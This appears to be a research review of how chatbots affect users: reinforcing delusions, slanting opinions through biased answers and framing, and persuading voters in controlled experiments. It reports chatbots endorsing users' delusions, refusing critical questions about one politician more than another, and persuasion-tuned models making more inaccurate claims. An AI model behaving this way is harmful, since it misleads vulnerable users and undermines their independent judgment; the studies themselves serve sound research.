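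Delusions usually develop as a user adds new details, describes strong feelings and asks for help with the next step, rarely through repeating one false claim. Each reply may seem reasonable given what came before. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that users tend to drift over days or weeks and rarely reach a single tipping point. It therefore recommends that safety tests follow whole conversations instead of grading only the last answer.

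*DelusionEval* (2026) comes closer to these conditions. It used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals to build 677 conversation histories, then tested whether chatbots continuing these histories showed any of 16 behaviours associated with such spirals. Current chatbots still showed such behaviours. The test is demanding because the earlier messages already contain another chatbot's agreement, and a model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given. But a person with a well-advanced delusion gives a chatbot this same kind of history.

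Some evidence also suggests that chatbots are getting better at handling these conversations. OpenAI tested its October 2025 version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. Its automated grader found that 92% of the responses met the company's guidelines, compared with 27% for the previous version. Those results overstate what we know, since OpenAI wrote the guidelines, trained the model to follow them and then graded it against them. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on challenging mental health conversations, they found 39% fewer undesirable responses, a useful but much smaller gain. The clinicians disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the responses.

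Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. In a simulation that Georgia Tech researchers reported in October 2026, a simple instruction reduced the reinforcement of delusions. Developers can apparently make chatbots much less accommodating, but we can't learn from a simulation whether a real user would listen or switch to another chatbot.

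### Does a chatbot that remembers its user draw people in?

Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations and tailor their answers to the user. Some psychiatrists suspect that this makes delusional spirals worse. *The Parallel Consultation* describes a proposed "amplification spiral", in which a chatbot adopts the user's language, personalises its replies and flatters them, until both are adding to the delusion.

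In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested some effects of personalisation in ordinary users. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly gave people a chatbot with no personal information, one that remembered the previous days' conversations, or one that had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

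People in all three groups grew to feel closer to the chatbot at about the same rate. They also came to see it as more competent and more useful, whether or not it had any information about them. Talking to it every day seems to have mattered more than the chatbot's memory.

To measure overreliance, the researchers had people think of unusual uses for a household object at the end of the study. Some of the chatbot's suggestions were impossible. People with a personalised chatbot did not accept significantly more of these than people without one. Those whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, by 0.17 standard deviations, but this result was exploratory and could be due to chance.

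Personalisation made people less willing to take advice at first. After the first session, both personalised groups scored 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations lower on advice uptake. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. That can't be the full explanation, because the chatbot with a memory had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, though its instructions to personalise may have changed its manner. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups, fastest in the group with the questionnaire-based chatbot, which had nearly caught up by the end.

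After five days, people in the memory and non-personalised groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The group with the questionnaire-based chatbot did not show this decline with friends and experts. The decline may matter more for delusions than closeness does, because friends are often the first to point out that a belief is strange. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we can't be sure that talking to one caused the decline. After a pilot, the researchers also adjusted the chatbots to stop them from amplifying emotions, which is one of critics' worries about ordinary products. Participants discussed set topics for only five days, so the results may not apply to someone who exchanges private messages with a chatbot about supernatural powers for three months.

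### What would show that chatbots cause psychosis?

No study has shown that people who use chatbots become psychotic more often than they would have without them. The record searches and chat logs lack a comparison group of similar people who did not use a chatbot. The randomised experiments have comparison groups, but they last a few weeks at most and do not measure delusions. Both the Danish and the Vanderbilt researchers say their results can't establish causation.

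There is much better evidence that chatbots can strengthen an existing delusion than that they can start psychosis in a healthy person. In the logs, chatbots endorse users' delusions, and doctors in two countries have seen patients get worse. The evidence that chatbots can start psychosis consists of little more than individual case reports and the three patients at Vanderbilt.

It would be unethical to give healthy people months of flattery to see who becomes ill, but a company could give a safeguard to a random half of its users a year before the rest and compare how many in each half have a first episode of psychosis. If 25 in 100,000 people normally have a first episode each year, and chatbots without the safeguard raise that to 27.5, researchers would need about 6.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI has enough users for this, though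 it would need their consent to consult their medical records. Counting worrying messages would be easier, but a safeguard might change what people type without changing what they believe.

National statistics are unlikely to show whether chatbots cause psychosis. If they caused one extra case a year for every 100,000 users, that would be 8,000 cases a year among ChatGPT's 800 million users. But the annual rate would rise only from 25 to 26 per 100,000, which researchers could easily mistake for ordinary variation or a change in how doctors diagnose psychosis.

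Better case reports would help in the meantime. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard calls for doctors to write up patients whose delusions appeared or worsened while they were using a chatbot. The most informative reports would include the full chat log, the date of the first symptom, and what happened when the patient stopped using the chatbot. If the delusions faded after the patient stopped, with no change in medication, and came back when the patient started using it again, the chatbot would be a much more likely cause.

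## Do ordinary answers shift opinions when no one is trying to persuade?

As far as anyone can tell, few chatbot users become deluded. Many more ask for a summary, some advice or help with an email. A chatbot could shift these users' opinions without stating anything false, by mentioning some facts and not others or by describing them favourably. In experiments, assistants that researchers had deliberately biased changed people's views. The effects of ordinary chatbots have mostly been small, and in one large test they were undetectable.

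### Writing with a biased assistant

Much of this research follows an experiment with an early writing assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good, and for the other half that it is bad.

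People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its position in their posts as people who wrote alone. Some accepted its suggestions to save time, but the assistant also affected participants' answers to a survey afterwards. In that survey, 35% of people who wrote alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had argued that it was. Each version of the assistant moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations. Only 10% of people called the suggestions unbalanced when the assistant shared their view, and 30% when it didn't.

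*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments that Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. An assistant that favoured the tests moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than a plain list of the same arguments did, so the arguments alone can't explain the whole effect.

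Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested words. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with their assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so this group probably disagreed with it from the start. That makes it harder to explain their shift as prior agreement.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, fracking or one of two other topics. The opinions of people with a biased assistant shifted towards its position, while those of people without one did not change. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

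A warning may fail because it doesn't restore the thoughts people would have had on their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI suggestions evaluate and elaborate on the AI's ideas instead of searching their memory for their own. Someone who reads a suggested sentence about wrongful convictions will think about wrongful convictions, even if she distrusts the assistant. Williams-Ceci also mentions that people may infer what they believe from what they have just written. The experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart.

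Warnings work better when people can check the AI's answers. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people sorted tissue samples by whether dark or light cells predominated. Telling them that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias, presumably because they could look at the cells again. People can't check an opinion about the death penalty in the same way. Telling people which way an AI is biased may also help. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), Americans who learned that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party found it less persuasive, though that chatbot was openly arguing a case.

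These writing assistants were all far more one-sided than normal autocomplete. In the 2023 experiment, 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned view. The results are therefore much better evidence of what a company could do with such a tool than of what ordinary ones are doing.

### Asking a biased chatbot for information

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot to learn about a subject. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one version lean liberal and another lean conservative, while the third was neutral.

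In one task, people asked about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They used the chatbot much like a search engine, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was. Democrats who used the conservative version still ended up with more conservative views than those who used the neutral one. In another task, people acted as a mayor dividing a budget among four services. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats shifted about 8 percentage points of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans shifted about as much the other way after talking to the liberal version.

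Recognising the bias did not noticeably protect people, though those who said they knew more about AI seemed slightly less affected. Fisher and colleagues note that neither comparison was randomised, so both findings are only correlations.

### How slanted are ordinary chatbots?

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, put political survey questions to more than 40 models and compared their answers with those of 60,000 American voters. Every model fell on the Democratic side. Most of this slant seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In three model families, the versions without that training were mostly near the political centre, while the finished versions were close to strong Democrats.

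The slant is less visible in ordinary use. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models 883 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT. Three AI judges rated between 64% and 80% of each model's answers as neutral. Liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model, with the widest gap for Mistral Large 3 (30% to 6%). The judges' ratings often differed, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

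A chatbot can also favour one side by declining to answer. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models about the policies of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. The models refused 36% of requests for the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 17% of such requests about Trump's.

### Do people absorb the slant?

Potter and colleagues then had American voters discuss Biden and Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo, without asking the models to persuade anyone. After five exchanges, Biden's lead in the sample had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. About a quarter of the neutral voters now leaned towards him, and nearly a fifth of Trump's supporters backed Trump less strongly. That is a large change for a presidential election, in which most campaigning has little effect.

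Aldahoul and colleagues found nothing similar with newer models. They had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and randomly decided for each topic whether a person would first talk to a chatbot for three minutes. For each topic, they chose the models whose survey answers leaned furthest left or right. When the models were not told to take a side, people's opinions moved 0.2 percentage points away from the model's position, which is indistinguishable from zero. Opinions moved clearly only when the researchers told the same models to argue for one side.

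This is good evidence against a large effect, but the study could have missed a small one. Converted to percentage points, the plausible range runs from roughly 1.7 points away from the model's side to 1.4 points towards it. The smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful was about 4 points. The answers people saw may also have had little slant, since a model that picks the liberal answer when forced to choose may still give a balanced account in conversation. Potter and colleagues' models, by contrast, consistently expressed pro-Biden views while talking to voters.

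But people can change their minds in an ordinary conversation without moving towards the chatbot's politics. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had most of their 4,088 American participants discuss policy proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, while the rest talked to a chatbot about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their view of at least one proposal. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.9 points out of 10 on American politics and 1.3 on rules for AI. These averages exaggerate the chatbots' influence, because they count movement in either direction and people rarely give the same rating twice.

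Hewitt and colleagues compared the net changes with those in earlier "deliberative polls", in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. Opinions tended to move in the same direction in both, but there was no such pattern among people who had talked about travel. This may be because people learned relevant facts from the chatbot, much as they would from briefing papers. For example, someone who learns how nuclear waste is stored may come to favour nuclear power, whatever the model's leaning.

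The deliberative polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, but the conversations with chatbots did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, but they did not test this.

### Wording and framing

A summary can be slanted even if every fact in it is correct. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans accurate summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, either from Wikipedia or written by GPT-4o. Those who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave more liberal answers to questions about strikes and school curricula than those who read Wikipedia's. The average difference was 0.1 points on a five-point scale, the same as if one reader in ten had moved one point.

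Wikipedia's account has its own framing, so the experiment measured a difference between two sources rather than how far GPT-4o is from neutral. It also covered only two events, though GPT-4o produced similarly liberal summaries of many others.

Framing can have a larger effect when people have no prior opinion. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries had made the reviews sound more positive. A shopper who has never heard of a headphone brand has no opinion of it to weigh against a positive summary, whereas most people already have some view on strikes.

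Prior opinions may also explain why partisans sometimes resist. In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, people's opinions shifted less when the model took a position against their own party. That result contradicted the researchers' prediction and their pilot study, so it needs replication. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests that people with extreme views can become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them, though its chatbots had instructions to persuade. But prior opinions can't fully explain when partisans resist. Fisher and colleagues' participants followed chatbots with the opposite political slant on obscure subjects like covenant marriage. They also did so when dividing a budget between services such as education and public safety, on which liberals and conservatives have different priorities.

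### Taking a chatbot's advice

People who ask a chatbot for advice want it to influence them, so the more useful question is whether they follow its advice too readily. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

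That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because 60% of the people who had only talked about hobbies also said they had followed advice. It is easy to say you followed advice, especially simple advice such as going for more walks, and nobody checked what people had done. It is more worrying that people were not much more selective when more was at stake. Over 60% said they had followed advice that an AI grader classed as high-stakes.

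Discussing a problem with the chatbot did not leave people better off than chatting with it about hobbies. They felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot or talked to a human adviser, so we can't tell whether either would have been better.

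Luettgau and colleagues screened every message for potentially harmful advice and found that fewer than 1% of participants would have seen any without the screening.

Moral advice is harder to judge because there is often no agreed answer. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, followed up their 2023 work on how ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice affects users. They found that people followed the advice as readily without reasons as with them. This was also true when people believed the advice came from a human moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma, and that chatbots make this problem worse mainly because they are so accessible.

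However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Both results can be right, because a bare recommendation gives people no reasoning to object to, while a bad argument may alert them that something is wrong. This fits Sperber and colleagues' view that people check the content of what they hear as well as its source.

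People do not always defer to machines. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people had seven artificial advisers and used their advice less than they could have. People may give an adviser too little weight when they have their own estimate to defend, and too much when they ask because they are stuck.

### How a question selects its answer

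Users also slant the answers they get, often without meaning to, because an LLM continues whatever text it receives. Suppose two neighbours ask a chatbot about a planned wind farm. One asks what damage turbines do to wildlife, and the other asks how they help the climate. Each gets five accurate points, and so five more reasons to hold the view they probably started with. This can happen without any sycophancy, because the chatbot has only answered the question each neighbour asked.

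This tendency was strong enough to interfere with Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. When people argued firmly for one side, GPT-3 started continuing their argument instead of the one in its hidden instructions, so the researchers had to insert a second instruction just before the last sentence each person had written.

Rephrasing a question can change a chatbot's answer even when the wording reveals nothing about the user. Aldahoul and colleagues rephrased their survey questions and measured how often each model gave the same answer. Agreement averaged about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a model that supported half of the proposals and opposed the other half, a score of 0.7 would mean changing its answer on about one in seven.

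What a user said earlier can affect later answers too. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give it statements typical of Republicans or Democrats, then asked it eight questions on other topics. The answers varied with the politics ChatGPT had inferred. Without any such statements, its answers were most like those for left-leaning users. So even a neutral question may get an answer shaped by what the user told the chatbot a month earlier.

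Most experiments on slant could miss the effect of selective questioning. If it moves people equally far in opposite directions, their average opinion stays the same, and a test of whether people move towards the chatbot's side will find nothing. A better test is whether opinions spread out. Hewitt and colleagues found that they did slightly, but not significantly more than among people who had talked about travel. Across the 30 decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, an ordinary chatbot brought people's opinions closer together. There is not yet good evidence that selective questioning drives opinions apart, but experiments may understate the effect, because participants who are assigned a topic may ask less loaded questions than people who choose their own.

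One easy precaution is to ask for the arguments on both sides, as many of Fisher and colleagues' participants did. When Aldahoul and colleagues told a model to present both sides, people's opinions ended up about the same as if they had not talked to it.

### How large are the shifts, and do they last?

A shift of 0.2 standard deviations, like the one from the biased writing assistant in 2023, would move an average person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile of opinion. GPT-4o's history summaries had an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, which would move the same person to about the 56th percentile, and either change would be hard to notice in a friend.

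A small shift could still matter if it reached enough people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that many people using the same biased model could sway a population's position on a policy. A shift of 1 percentage point, which Aldahoul and colleagues could not rule out, would decide a close referendum. But it would have to push most people the same way and last until they voted.

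Little is known about how long the shifts last. The experiments on opinions measured them in the same session as the conversation or writing task. Luettgau and colleagues followed up after two to three weeks, but they asked about actions and well-being rather than opinions. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of a single conversation to fade within days or weeks, as the effects of campaign advertisements usually do.

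Regular use could add to a shift before it fades, but the total would level off. Suppose that a weekly conversation moves someone by 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and that half of any shift disappears each week. Her total shift just after each conversation would climb towards 0.2 points, where she would lose as much each week as she gained. If only a tenth disappeared each week, the total would climb towards a full point, which is a large change on that scale. The rate of fading therefore matters more than the size of any single shift, and researchers could measure it by asking the same people again a month later.

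## How strongly can a chatbot that argues a case change minds?

A campaign, a charity or a government could also tell a chatbot to argue for a position. In experiments, chatbots with such instructions have typically moved people's opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, and in 2026 they persuaded people more than champion debaters did in text conversations. But most of the shift fades within months, and few people seem willing to have such a conversation outside a study.

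### The standard experiment

Participants rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with a statement, such as that the minimum wage should rise. They then talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group either has a neutral chat about something else or doesn't chat at all, and also rates the statement a second time. The chatbot's effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings.

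That effect is an average, so ten points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and nobody else moved. Someone who moves 10 points, from 20 to 30, still disagrees.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

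Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word argument it had written. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in the United States, so the benefit of conversation may depend on how researchers set it up.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for the common fear that ever larger models will become irresistible, but little for another common fear, that chatbots will exploit what they know about each person. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining was associated with a 1.6-point gain in persuasion. Yet two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size but had different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

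Giving the model personal details added only 0.4 points. In some versions, the details included the person's age, party, education and reasons for their opinion. The researchers did not test a chatbot that had information about someone from months of private conversation, so the result is mainly evidence against worries about conventional political targeting.

Training for persuasion added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of models whose weights anyone can download, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024. So a group with little money could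 build a persuasive chatbot without a leading developer's cooperation.

The researchers also compared eight sets of instructions for the model. Telling it to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques from research on persuasion, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views at length before arguing, did worse than that simple instruction.

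The researchers used a statistical model to identify the conversations likely to be most persuasive. In those conversations, opinions moved by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

### More claims, fewer of them accurate

The factual instruction seems to work by raising claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Across all the chatbot versions they tested, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasiveness.

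However, the settings that produced more claims often made them less accurate. An AI system rated 81% of 466,769 claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims received that rating with the factual instruction, compared with 78% with the other instructions.

In the most persuasive conversations, the chatbots made about 22 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. In the average conversation, they made fewer than six, of which 16% were inaccurate. A person in one of the most persuasive conversations would therefore get roughly three times as many accurate claims as average and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

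David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a chatbot pressed for more evidence eventually runs out and starts making things up. On this explanation, the errors are a by-product of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to use fabricated information, which did not make it more persuasive. But the test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from comparing the study's conditions, where versions that made more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

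If Rand is right, the trade-off should be worst for positions with little evidence behind them and less severe for better-informed models. The second prediction has some support, since among models given identical later training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, that tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a person. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to provide information.

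The human persuaders included ordinary people from an online panel, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
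|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Many of these shifts were large enough to make people switch sides. Of the people who opposed a policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI. The figure for human persuaders ranged from 24% to 34%, depending on the group.

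The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

The AI lost its lead when it had to write replies about as short and as slowly as the human debaters did. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words every 92 seconds, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way.

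In the last experiment, people had a conversation about Save the Children and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a professional canvasser raised donations by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. However, people may give away a small bonus more easily than their own savings.

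These contests favored the AI in some ways. Canvassers don't usually work by typing, and much of their skill may lie in voice and presence. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply. They didn't know the people they were talking to, so we can't tell from the results whether an AI would be more persuasive than a friend. But many campaigns already text voters, and the AI's speed would be an advantage there.

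### Is it really the number of claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it gave people more information. Limiting the length and speed of its replies cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. People then rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness.

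This influence differs from sycophancy, since these chatbots often argued against what people already thought. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, so an unusually forceful style doesn't explain its lead. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot was about equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human.

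But claim density is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Slowing the AI down changed the length and speed of its replies as well as the number of claims, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The coached debaters were also as persuasive as the slowed AI with far fewer claims. Coaching raised their claims by 54%, or 1.6 per conversation, which implies that they made fewer than five, compared with the slowed AI's 12. Their claims must have been more persuasive on average, or they must have persuaded people in some other way.

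*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives more direct evidence that telling a chatbot to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. The study tested the same factual instruction on newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people, on the US minimum wage and on college fees for illegal immigrants. Overall, the instruction made no difference. In the second experiment, it seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive, but it made GPT-5 much less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade, and by only 11 with the factual instruction.

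They then had an AI model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. People's views shifted no further when a chatbot relied more on named sources and numbers. Their views shifted most when it urged them to do something, such as call their representative. The urging may not have caused that shift, because a chatbot may suggest a phone call only once the person has begun to agree. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made. GPT-5's drop is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the instructions at random.

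The safest conclusion is that chatbots can persuade people with ordinary arguments, without personal data or psychological tricks. But none of these experiments randomly varied how much the chatbot flattered people, so its manner may matter too. For example, a polite tone may keep people reading long enough to take in 37 claims.

### Voters in three countries

People may change their minds more easily about a policy than about a candidate. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. A chatbot argued for one of the candidates over three rounds of messages, with instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew it would try to persuade them.

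*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier presidential elections. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), chatbots moved voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate by about 10 points.

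News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that, according to Rand, about one person in ten in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported a change in voting intention. The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most Americans had known Trump for years, while many Massachusetts voters had probably thought little about psychedelics, so people may move further when they have fewer settled opinions. This may also partly explain why Canadians and Poles moved further than Americans, since Mark Carney in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland were new to electoral politics, although their opponents were not.

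Here too, the chatbot became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at arguing in general, which could explain some of the drop.

The chatbots were instructed to be truthful and most of their claims were accurate, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that this reflects gaps in the models' knowledge.

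### How long do the shifts last?

The experiments on persuasion have followed people for longer than the experiments on ordinary answers. About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month, according to Vargiu and Nai. In Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked to debaters, canvassers and AI systems about political issues, and 2,782 of them rated their opinions again. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the first, they detected no remaining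 effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers.

If 60% of the remaining shift faded every month, only 1% would be left after five months, but 14% was left in the follow-up. The studies used different models and people, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that what remains after the first month fades more slowly. A lasting shift of 2 points from one 14-minute conversation is small but not trivial. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations would add to it.

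### From paid participants to real campaigns

Almost everyone in these experiments was paid to take part, and they may have told researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that this would be unlikely to produce an effect that lasted for months. They also found that the AI's lead over human persuaders held in people's first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. This reasonably answers doubts about sincerity, but the experiments don't cover people who would never agree to such a conversation, and the researchers accept that these people may respond differently.

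Campaigns would also weigh chatbots against other ways of spending their money. In early 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 were about as persuasive as campaign-style videos. By August, newer models were more persuasive than the videos. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment on college fees, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. But people gave the chatbot more of their attention, because the typical chatbot wrote over 600 words and the video lasted a minute at most.

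Voters are seldom willing to spend much time talking to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to one. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. After trying three ways of recruiting people, the researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

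That comparison depends on an assumption that favors the chatbot. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's experimental effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. If they had used the median, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. On the researchers' own assumptions, showing their Meta advertisement to 130 million Americans would win only about 57,000 votes.

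Rival persuaders would reduce the effect further. In most of these experiments, people heard one side and gave their opinion straight away, but in an election both sides could use chatbots. Suppose equal numbers of Harris and Trump voters had each talked to the other side's chatbot in 2024. Going by Lin and colleagues' averages, Trump voters would have moved 3.9 points towards Harris and Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump, a net shift of about 1.2 points towards Harris across both groups. Rivals can also accuse the chatbot of political bias, which reduced ChatGPT's influence in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*.

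These obstacles fit Hugo Mercier's view that mass persuasion usually fails, but they matter less to a company whose chatbot people already use. It would not have to recruit users, and hundreds of millions of people talk to such chatbots every week. Aldahoul and colleagues found that a single instruction can make a model that had little influence on people's politics change their opinions. A developer that gave such an instruction would risk being discovered and losing users, but its chatbot could reach far more people than a campaign's.

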